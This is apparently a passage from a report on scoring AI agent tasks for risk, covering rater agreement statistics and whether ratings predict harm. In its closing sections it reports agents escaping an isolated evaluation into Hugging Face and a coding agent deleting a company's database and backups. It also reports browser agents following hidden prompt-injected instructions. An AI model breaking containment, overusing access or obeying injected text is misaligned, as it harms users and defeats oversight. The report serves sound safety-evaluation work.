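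A profile shows which safeguard would help. Task E scores 3 for irreversibility, so a backup would help, and Task C scores 3 for autonomy, so a reviewer would help. Totals of 6 and 8 don't show which safeguard to use.

Profiles also allow some comparisons without weights. Task D scores at least as high as Task C on every dimension and higher on four, so no rule that treats higher scores as more coupling could rank Task C above Task D. This reasoning orders six of the ten pairs: D is above A, B and C; C is above A and B; and E is above B.

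The other four pairs are A and B, A and E, C and E, and D and E. Some of these are hard choices, such as whether Task D's many open decisions matter more than Task E's permanent loss. But Tasks A and E are on the list only because the draft's wording is open and the deletion rule is exact. Software that compared only the profiles would leave these two unranked, although a manager would see at once that the deletion needs more care.

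## Checking whether raters agree

Anyone who compares profiles assumes that another rater would give the tasks the same scores. The dispute over whether a sent email is irreversible shows that one disagreement can determine whether a task may start. The firm should therefore find out how often its raters disagree before it acts on a score.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two raters score the same way. This share can be high just because one score is very common. Kappa corrects for that by taking out the agreement that chance would produce:

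κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means agreement below that level.

Suppose two raters each label 200 tool calls as reversible or irreversible, and each calls 90% of them reversible. By chance, both would choose "reversible" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "irreversible" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so pₑ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 85% of the calls, kappa is low:

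κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

If each rater had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Each rater marked 20 of the 200 calls as irreversible, but only five calls were on both lists. A firm that required approval for irreversible calls would hold up mostly different calls depending on whose list it used.

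Published results show the same effect. In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), human reviewers and an AI evaluator agreed in 94 of 100 tasks on whether an agent had succeeded, and kappa was 0.84. In *AStockArena* (2026), which tests AI agents that trade shares, two sets of annotations matched on 94.4% of 1,293 coherence labels, but kappa was only 0.48. The first study had a reasonable mix of successes and failures, whereas nearly every label in the second was "coherent". One set of annotations had 15 "partially coherent" labels and the other had 77, with only ten cases in common.

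*AStockArena* also reports Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. AC1 is 0.94 for the same coherence labels. In the example of 200 tool calls, it would be about 0.82, while kappa is 0.17. A high AC1 is reassuring if raters mostly need to recognise ordinary cases, but the firm cares most about the rare irreversible ones, so kappa is the safer guide.

Kappa can't be calculated when both raters give every case the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happened in *Interactive Reward Agent*, where the reviewers and the AI evaluator called every Chrome browser task a failure. A firm that tested its raters only on harmless drafts would have the same problem.

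Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to three or more raters. For ordered scores, a weighted kappa treats scores of 0 and 3 as a worse disagreement than scores of 2 and 3. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels don't establish whether the agreement is good enough for a particular decision.

### Three raters and ten applications

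In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested whether people can rate an agent by reading its code. Inspecting the code avoids the expense and possible harm of running the agent, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave with real users or what effects will build up over time.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of one or more agents. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

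| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed sequence | Interaction has no set end | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to both the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
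| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |

Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.64. The two attributes with the best agreement depend largely on settings that a rater can look up. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and others that limit the number of rounds in an interaction.

AutoGen also has a setting for running code, but Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add another framework, so a rater can't tell from the setting alone what an application can do. One rater might check only the setting while another traces a custom tool through several files. Environment is similarly hard to rate because an application that looks confined may reach other systems through their programming interfaces. For observability, the raters struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer from information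 that lets a user understand what the agent is doing.

The choice of applications may also have lowered the kappa for actions. In the final consensus scores for actions, eight of the ten applications were at the higher level, two were at the middle level and none were at the lower. If the raters' separate scores had the same spread, chance agreement was 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to about 78% raw agreement. The consensus scores for orchestration were more evenly spread, with two lower, five middle and three higher. On the same assumption, chance agreement was 38%, and a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to about 80% raw agreement.

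By this estimate, the raters agreed about as often on actions as on orchestration. They agreed least often on observability, at about 74%. The estimate is rough because it uses consensus scores instead of each rater's own and covers only ten applications. If one rater changed a single score on an application where all three had agreed, the kappa for actions would drop by about 0.2. The kappa of 0.30 for actions is therefore weak evidence that people can't rate actions, though custom tools do make rating difficult.

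It can also be unclear what a rating of human involvement means, even when raters agree well. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. In two of their applications, one agent consulted a person while the agents doing most of the work did not. Raters could agree on a score for such an application without knowing whether anyone reviews the steps that matter.

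*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports much higher agreement about autonomy, with a kappa of 0.94 between two researchers using a five-level scale. But the researchers were classifying developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, which is easier than finding out how much autonomy an application has. They also used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical.

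### Checking labels made by a model

Three people can read the code of ten applications but not of 19,388 tool servers, so *How are AI agents used?* relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its labels and had people label samples as a check. Eight people each labelled 100 tools, and six each labelled 100 servers. All had a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning. They chose their labels without seeing the model's. This is a stricter test than in earlier work, where people saw the model's answer and judged whether it was acceptable.

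| Label | Object | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | Tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | Server | 78% | 0.5 |
| Type of tool, where the purpose matched | Tool | 85% | 0.5 |
| Task domain | Tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Task domain | Server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general-purpose | Server | 72% | 0.3 |

The percentages measure agreement between people and the model, but the kappas probably measure agreement among people. Stein calls the 0.32 for task domain "human-human" in the main text, and describes kappa in a caption as a figure across the 14 people. The appendix is less clear because it puts each kappa straight after a percentage, which suggests that both describe the same comparison. If the kappas do measure agreement among people, they don't show how far the model's agreement with people exceeded chance.

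The 72% agreement on whether servers are narrow or general-purpose is weaker than it looks. Across the whole dataset, the model put only 14.3% of tools on general-purpose servers. If the servers that people checked had a similar split, someone who labelled every server "narrow" would have matched the model about 86% of the time. The growth in general-purpose tools that Stein reports depends on this label, so it is less certain than the growth in action tools.

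### Why actions were easier to label one at a time

Actions were the hardest attribute to rate in AutoGen applications, yet the split between perception, reasoning and action had the highest kappa in the table above. Raters judged whole applications in one study and single tools in the other. To classify a single tool, a rater reads its name and description and decides whether it changes anything. Most people can tell that "read_file" is perception and "edit_file" is action. To rate an application, the rater has to find every tool it could use and then judge how much those tools together allow it to do.

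The labels were also more evenly spread. The model labelled 51% of all the tools as perception, 13% as reasoning and 36% as action, so agreement by chance is much less likely than in a sample where eight of ten applications have the same score.

Raters agreed less about whole servers than about single tools. Kappa was 0.7 for the directness of a single tool's impact and 0.5 for the most direct impact available on a server. For task domain, it fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Different people labelled the tools and the servers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the pattern supports labelling each tool before scoring directness, as the firm's procedure already does. If two raters disagree about Task D, they can compare their tool lists and see whether one of them missed the telephone.

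### One model rating a million actions

Anthropic used Claude to rate far more actions than a group of people could. Claude scored a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's customer traffic, rating each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

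Automatically sending meeting reminders, which resembles Task C, averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. The two jobs are in a sensible order on both scales, but the numbers have no fixed meaning because Anthropic didn't define each level. It relied on Claude's general judgement so that the scores could reflect considerations its staff hadn't thought of.

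Another rater might rank the jobs the same way but score each one two points higher. Comparisons between jobs would not change, but a rule requiring approval for scores above 5 would apply to many more of them. Because one model did all the scoring, the results can't show how closely a second rater would agree.

Claude also judged that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when the agent moderates someone's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although a customer's staff may check results in ways Anthropic can't see.

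Labels for irreversible calls are hard to check because such calls are so rare. For example, a labeller might find 400 of the 500 truly irreversible calls in a set of 100,000, but wrongly flag 398 others. It would label 99.5% of all calls correctly and report that 0.8% are irreversible, but half of its flags would be wrong. Anthropic's labels may be much better than this, but high overall accuracy wouldn't prove it.

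Even a perfectly accurate 0.8% would describe single calls, and a firm has to decide about whole tasks. If a task makes 100 calls and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So more than half of such tasks would include at least one irreversible step, even though the chance per call looks negligible. The chance of at least one in a task would be 15% with 20 calls and 98% with 500.

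An agent that sends one email to a customer will often send more, so real calls aren't independent. Suppose 10,000 tasks make 100 calls each, and 8,000 of the million calls are irreversible. If no task has more than one irreversible call, 80% of tasks include one. If the irreversible calls come in batches of 20, with each batch in a different task, only 4% of tasks include any. In both cases 0.8% of calls are irreversible, so a sample of single calls can't show which case is closer to reality.

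The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A programming agent that edits files all afternoon contributes hundreds of calls, while one that reads a customer's account, writes a reminder and sends it contributes three. The last of those three is irreversible by Anthropic's example, so the firm can't use the 0.8% as an estimate for Task C.

### When the second rater sees the first answer

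In their survey of 30 agent products, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, or 1,350 entries, and found discrepancies in 37 (2.7%). This low rate may overstate how often independent raters would agree, because one annotator filled in each entry and at least one other checked it, so the second person started from an existing answer. A reviewer who would have chosen L3 may let an L4 stand if the reasons given for it are plausible.

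Most of the entries were also facts to look up, such as a product's price or the country where its developer is registered. Only 30 of the 1,350 entries were autonomy levels. Even if reviewers had disputed ten of those 30, the overall discrepancy rate could still have been 2.7%.

Many autonomy entries were ranges, too. The entry for Claude Code is L1 to L4, which covers four of the five levels. A reviewer is unlikely to object to such a wide range.

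The procedure had strengths for a survey. Seven authors each handled particular categories of information across all the products, so one person applied the autonomy scale to every agent. They practised on examples first and revised the instructions as they went. They used GPT-5.2 to search for errors and gave companies four weeks to send corrections, though only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. These steps help to catch wrong facts, but they don't show whether a second person, working alone, would have assigned the same autonomy levels.

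### Evidence on reversibility, delay and openness

The most direct evidence suggests that raters often disagree about reversibility. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), annotators judged actions in mobile apps, such as tapping a button. They agreed only 55.5% of the time on reversibility, but 95.0% of the time on whether an action's overall impact was minimal, moderate or significant. They were supposed to choose "minimal" if an agent could safely act without their confirmation and "significant" if they would want to step in themselves. People may therefore agree on when they want control over an action even if they disagree on whether it can be undone. Neither percentage is corrected for chance, so the 95.0% could partly reflect one very common answer, and a correction would lower the 55.5%.

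Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with their five reversibility classes. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the draft list, rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, the class for actions that someone can undo exactly, but he put only two there.

The 51% match doesn't measure independent agreement, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi report no kappa. Their explanation of why ratings differed is more useful than the percentage. The ratings depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could reverse it, and whether to count things that might go wrong. The firm's own scale leaves some of these questions open, so its raters could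 disagree in the same way.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied the related question of when an agent should stop and ask. Three computer science students independently read 156 short scenarios and chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right.

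This study also has the closest evidence on underspecification. In eight of the twelve scenarios that deliberately left out a fact the agent needed, a majority of the students chose "ask for a missing fact". This tests whether people notice a gap, which is easier than grading how much an instruction leaves open. For the firm's openness score, raters would have to agree on which plans are acceptable and which differ materially.

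None of these studies measured agreement on evaluation delay. Raters may find delay easier to rate than the other dimensions because they can count days, but they must first agree on what they are waiting for. Two raters could agree on every date for Task D and still differ by a point if only one of them waits for evidence that the system caused the fall.

Delay also makes it harder to compare raters fairly. *WebGuard* (2025) let annotators who labelled the risk of website actions change a label after seeing the result, because some consequences appear only afterwards. That probably improves the labels, but a rater who has seen the outcome is not making the same judgement as one who has not. The firm's ratings have to be ready before a task starts, so its raters should work without knowing how past jobs turned out.

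### A test the firm could run

The firm should start with written anchors, which describe what earns each score. The scales for the five tasks already have short anchors, but the firm should add its rulings on borderline cases, such as an email that reveals another customer's details.

Each anchor should cover a single dimension. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses a five-level scale on which level 4 covers "irreversible actions or system-level permissions". One rater could choose 4 because the action is irreversible, and another because it requires system-level permissions. Their scores would match even though they had different reasons.

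Raters can disagree even when they share instructions. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to mark where someone should have intervened in a series of 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, so one pair agreed less often than they would have by chance. So the firm has to test its anchors on people who didn't write them.

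Two raters should then score the same jobs from the same description of the deployment, without seeing each other's scores or any suggested by a model. Five tasks are too few, so the firm could use 60 past or planned jobs. If the raters agreed on 80% and chance agreement was 40%, kappa would be 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.17. With only ten jobs, the margin would be about 0.41.

The 60 jobs should include enough high-scoring ones to test whether raters agree on them. Waghmare and Sufi similarly included every tool from their two rarest classes. Kappa for the 60 jobs would describe this selected set, not an ordinary week, when most jobs are harmless drafts.

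The set should also include pairs of jobs that differ in one respect, such as Task E with and without a tested backup, where only the irreversibility score should change. In Pochampally's study, a simple rule that looked for certain words matched the students' majority answers in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models. But it changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs that differed in a feature such as reversibility. Two raters who both react to the word "delete" could likewise get a high kappa while missing such differences.

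Each rater should score some jobs twice, a few weeks apart, to show whether their scores are consistent. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), one coder's standard for a category called "Think Aloud" shifted partway through the work. When the coder relabeled the first 65 items, the old and new labels had a kappa of only 0.40 for that category, compared with 0.84 or more for every other. If one rater's scores drift like this, a low kappa between two raters doesn't prove that they hold different views.

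The firm should calculate a separate weighted kappa for each dimension, because an overall value can obscure low agreement on one of them. For the AutoGen applications, kappa was 0.64 overall but 0.30 for actions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also recommends reading agreement one dimension at a time, because some of its dimensions were more subjective than others.

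When a rule depends on a cut-off, the firm should also calculate kappa for whether each rating meets the cut-off. The firm's first rule applies only when irreversibility is 3, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 matters far more than one between 0 and 1. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft classes with classes derived from tool developers' labels. The classes differed for 118 of 481 tools, but only 61 of those differences changed whether the agent would need approval.

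The firm should calculate these figures before the raters discuss their disagreements, and it should keep the original scores. Suppose the raters agreed on irreversibility for 42 of the 60 jobs, which gives a kappa of 0.5 if chance agreement is 40%. If 14 of the 18 disagreements were about sent emails, a clearer anchor for emails might fix most of them. The firm would need to test the new anchor on new jobs, because the raters would remember their scores for the old ones.

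If agreement on a dimension stays low, the firm can use the higher of the two scores whenever a rule depends on it, though this will send some tasks for approval unnecessarily. The firm could also replace the score with questions that raters answer more consistently, such as whether the firm has restored this database from a backup in the past month.

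## Testing whether the ratings predict harm

Predictive validity is how well a rating given beforehand forecasts what later goes wrong. It needs a separate test from agreement between raters, because raters can read the scale in the same way, agree on every score, and still be wrong about which tasks cause harm.

### What a test needs

The firm has to set its ratings before the work starts, because a rater who already knows that a deletion destroyed something important will find it easy to give the task a 3. The firm should therefore store each score with its date and a description of the deployment.

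The firm also has to define harm in advance, without just restating the rating. If "harm" meant any mistake that can't be undone, tasks with high irreversibility scores would cause more of it by definition. A loss of more than $1,000 would be a fairer definition, since many permanent mistakes cost almost nothing. The definition also needs a time limit long enough for harm to appear. If the firm stops counting after a quarter, Task E, the deletion of old customer records, will probably look harmless, because the firm may not need a missing record for years.

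A count of harmful runs means little without a count of uneventful ones. A run is one occasion on which the system carries out a task. Suppose Task C, which sends daily reminders without approval, has caused four incidents and Task E has caused one. Those counts alone would make Task C look four times as dangerous. But if Task C has run 400 times and Task E twice, harm followed 1% of Task C's runs and half of Task E's, although two runs are too few to trust the second figure.

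### When safeguards hide a good rating

Serious incidents are rare, so even a very good rating is hard to test. Suppose a company expects one incident in 10,000 runs. It flags the 5% of runs with the highest scores, and those runs account for 80% of the risk.

| | Runs | Expected incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 0.8 | 1 in 625 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 0.2 | 1 in 47,500 |

A flagged run is 76 times as likely to end in an incident as an unflagged one. Yet 624 out of 625 flagged runs will end without an incident, so the staff who review them may decide the flag is a waste of time. The company's 10,000 runs may not persuade them otherwise, because there is a 37% chance that no run ends in an incident and a 45% chance that no flagged run does. The company would need 100,000 runs to expect even ten incidents.

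Now suppose the company acts on the flag. It adds backups and approvals to the flagged runs, which cut their risk by 99%. The expected number of incidents among them falls from 0.8 to 0.008, a rate of 1 in 62,500 runs. Flagged runs are now safer than unflagged ones, so an analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that the flag was useless. If the company then dropped the flag and the safeguards, the risk of those runs would return to 1 in 625.

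The firm's scores make this harder to work out because they include some safeguards. A clerk's approval lowers a task's scores for directness and autonomy, and a tested backup lowers Task E's irreversibility from 3 to 1. The firm should therefore keep two sets of scores, one that includes safeguards and one that leaves them out. It can check the first against the harm that occurs and the second against the mistakes that the safeguards caught, such as messages the clerk refused to send.

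Caught mistakes are also much more common. If the clerk stops one message in a hundred, 10,000 messages will provide 100 events to study instead of one. But the common mistakes may have different causes from the rare disasters, so a score that predicts wrong invoice amounts may not predict the leak of a customer's account details. A clerk who approves every message without reading it will also catch no mistakes, making the system look perfect.

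### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues write in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They reached this conclusion by reasoning rather than measurement. They collected statements about what agents do, and about their benefits and harms, from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered what would happen to each value as a model controlled more of a program. Their five levels of autonomy range from a model whose output has no effect on how the program runs to one that writes and runs new code.

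Mitchell and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy increases the risk for nine of the values. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they expect it to bring both risks and benefits. They didn't count incidents or runs at any level.

Parts of the reasoning are persuasive. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they didn't think to block. Errors can also build up when each step depends on the one before. But these arguments are about systems that differ only in autonomy, and firms don't choose autonomy at random. If they let agents run alone mainly on password resets, the most autonomous agents could have the fewest serious incidents. That wouldn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because the same agents might do far more damage in other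 jobs.

Their historical example has a similar limit. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. The case shows how much a human check can matter, but it can't be used to estimate how often disaster follows when nobody checks.

### Incidents in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agent products and found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight: Claude Code, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Perplexity Comet and ServiceNow's agents. They say documented security incidents were concentrated in browser agents, which also had some of the highest autonomy levels in the survey. Two of the five browser agents had documented weaknesses to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the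 agent reads.

This fits the idea that autonomy is dangerous, but where an agent gets its input may matter more than how autonomous it is. Browser agents read pages written by strangers, which gives attackers an easy way in whether or not a person approves each step. Business agents can also run without human involvement, yet only three of the 13 business platforms are among the eight products. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, can reach the highest autonomy level but works mainly with a company's internal data.

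The counts can't separate these explanations. Staufer and colleagues had no figures for how often people used each product, and a popular product gives users more chances to find problems and researchers more reason to look for them. The total of eight also combines incidents with security concerns, so it includes weaknesses that may never have hurt anyone. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. The survey used only public information and found none for 66% of the business platforms' safety entries. A company would have little reason to disclose that its agent had damaged the company's records. The survey also covered only five browser agents, so documenting prompt injection in one more would raise the share from 40% to 60%.

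### Incident studies from 2026

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing autonomy directly. It collected 487 public records of events involving agents and other autonomous systems, and separated those in which someone suffered a real consequence from those in which researchers only demonstrated a weakness. A generative AI system had taken the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved real harm.

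The share of records with harm rose steeply with autonomy, but so did the share that came from real events instead of researchers' reports. The last column of the table shows what the share with harm would be if every autonomy group had the same mix of sources. That column covers all 487 records, and the other columns cover the 336.

| Autonomy | Records | From researchers' disclosures or demonstrations | Share with harm | Share with harm, same mix of sources |
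|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 76 | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 23 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 117 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 26 | 54% | 45% |

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it before anyone gets hurt, so only three of their 242 records involved harm, compared with 78 of the other 94. Assistants look safe in the fourth column mainly because nearly all the records about them came from researchers. Most of the difference disappears when the systems are compared using the same mix of sources. The adjusted figures are rough, especially for systems that need approval, because only three of all 487 records describe real events involving those systems. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pattern does not show an effect of autonomy.

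Even a clear pattern would not have shown the risk of running an agent, because the percentages are the share of records that involved harm, not the share of runs that did. The coders also assigned autonomy levels after the events, based on how independently the system had acted, whereas a firm has to score a system before it knows what the system will do. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record reversibility, but too few of the sources described it. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear, though their main finding is a warning against reading too much into the counts.

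*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases. It classified autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system led the work. Of the incidents, 453 involved low autonomy and 242 involved high autonomy. These counts don't show that low autonomy is more dangerous, because the databases don't record how many conversations and jobs of each kind passed without incident.

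All 12 types of failure that Wang and colleagues identified occurred at both levels of autonomy, but some were more common at one level than the other. In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Of these, 54 involved high autonomy, which is 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, and the other 6 make up 1% of the remaining incidents. This gap is partly a result of how the categories are defined. A system counts as highly autonomous because it acts between the points at which people are involved, so people will have fewer chances to stop it.

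Failures that nobody could properly repair were split more evenly, with 22 at low autonomy and 20 at high. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it came back after three days. Cases like this support scoring reversibility separately from autonomy, though 42 incidents are too few to show how the two interact. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, which describe only what the public record contains. They also checked 280 of the database entries their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests they missed more than 200 in all.

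In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined whether anyone or anything had stopped the AI system in each incident. He had two language models code 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Someone or something stopped the system in 18% of the cases involving tools with no autonomy, 23% of those involving systems that assisted a person's decision, and 32% of those involving agents.

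The last figure could mean that autonomous systems cause harm that needs stopping more urgently, or that institutions are quicker to act against them. Perez says his evidence can't distinguish the two. He also warns that the coding for autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study. Only 120 of the cases involved agents, and 81 of those involved physical harm, so they provide little evidence about software that sends payment reminders. The database has the same problem as the company with the 99% safeguard, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported.

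### METR's messiness ratings

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes successes as well as failures, so it avoids one weakness of the incident databases. For the study, METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, rated software and research tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors that make real work "messy". The table groups the factors by the coupling dimension each most resembles.

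| Nearest dimension | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Mistakes that permanently lower the score; no easy way to start again; a limited resource |
| Evaluation delay | Effects that are hard to trace to a cause; no supplied way to check an answer; scoring that isn't fully automatic |
| Underspecification | Scoring rules that are partly hidden; requirements that the instructions only imply |
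| None | A changing environment; opponents that exploit weaknesses; real-time coordination; a real-life source; a need to seek information; a novel situation; a need for the agent to modify itself; a need for it to improve itself |

Each factor that applied added one point to a task's messiness score. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On one of the two task sets, each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8.1%, after allowing for how long the task would take a person. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not.

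This is evidence that people can use ratings of a task's properties to forecast something about an agent's success, but it isn't evidence that they can forecast harm. An agent can carry out Task E perfectly under a badly worded rule and destroy thousands of records that the firm needs. It can also fail completely at Task A, drafting a reminder, and do no more harm than leaving the clerk with a useless page. Even the factor for irreversible mistakes concerns the agent's test score, since the rater had to judge whether a fairly weak human worker would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering that score in the first half of the task.

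The ratings may also work less well elsewhere than these numbers suggest. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks hard for the models of the time, and warn that the relationship may be weaker for much older or newer models. Models have since improved enough to nearly saturate even METR's enlarged set of tasks by early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A rating has few failures to predict when agents complete almost every task.

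One of the study's experiments shows how unreliable intuition can be here. An agent had to find a fact in a collection of files, and Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names. The messier version took people 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of attempts instead of 34%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. The messier version left out the phrase, so o1 searched more widely.

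### How people cope when automation fails

Research on automation offers a stronger test, because experimenters can choose how much a machine does and then make it fail. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, people generally performed better while the machine worked and worse when it failed. They also understood less of what was going on. These problems seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to helping choose an action.

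Where that boundary lies matters for the firm's autonomy scale, on which scores change most when a person stops approving actions. Suppose a system picks the customers to contact and a clerk approves its list. The task would score only 1 for autonomy, even though the system already chooses actions and the clerk might be slow to notice a bad choice.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They questioned whether results from simplified laboratory tasks apply to complex work, where trained teams have many other sources of information.

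A fatal Tesla crash described by Wang and colleagues is closer to the laboratory result. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the system was on, despite repeated warnings. One crash can't settle the dispute, and a clerk reading payment reminders may not behave like a driver or a nuclear operator. The experiments measure how people cope once a machine has failed, but a firm also needs to know how often its system will fail.

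### Severity scores and exploited flaws

Security researchers have tested severity ratings against what attackers do. Many organisations first repair the software flaws that score highest on CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale that OWASP's agent scores are based on. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) compared the scores of flaws that attackers had exploited with those of similar flaws they hadn't. It found that repairing a flaw only because of its high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random.

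FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems using attacks observed in October 2023.

| Rule for choosing flaws to repair | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught | Selected flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
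| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS chance of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

The severity rule caught more of the exploited flaws than the forecast did, but only by selecting more than half of all flaws. The forecast caught nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws with about one-twentieth of the work.

The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. Coupling scores may have the same limit. Task E's irreversibility score of 3 describes what happens if the deletion rule is wrong, not how likely the rule is to be wrong. Coupling may therefore predict the size of a loss better than the chance of one, and a test that counts every incident equally would miss this. The firm could record how much damage each incident did as well as the number of incidents.

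It would be hard to build an EPSS for agents today because there is much less data on harm to learn from. Attackers exploited nearly 4,000 of the flaws in FIRST's comparison in a single month, while Kumar and colleagues found 81 cases of real harm by generative agents across several years of public records. EPSS also draws on sensors that detect attempted attacks, whether or not the victim reports them. The closest equivalent for agents would be companies' own logs, linked to records of what happened afterwards. Anthropic's risk scores for nearly a million tool calls could provide the ratings for such a dataset, but they don't include a record of which calls caused harm.

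### Ratings that go out of date

A forecast can fail because the rater described the system incorrectly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. A rater who assumed the isolation worked would have listed no channel to the outside world and given the evaluation a 0 for directness. Raters should therefore also list what the system could reach if a barrier failed, and someone should test the barriers before the firm relies on them.

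Ordinary permissions can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that was working on a routine job for a company called PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains, but the token could also delete live data. The agent deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. A rater who listed the token by its purpose would have missed its ability to delete data, and might also have given the company credit for backups that the same token could destroy.

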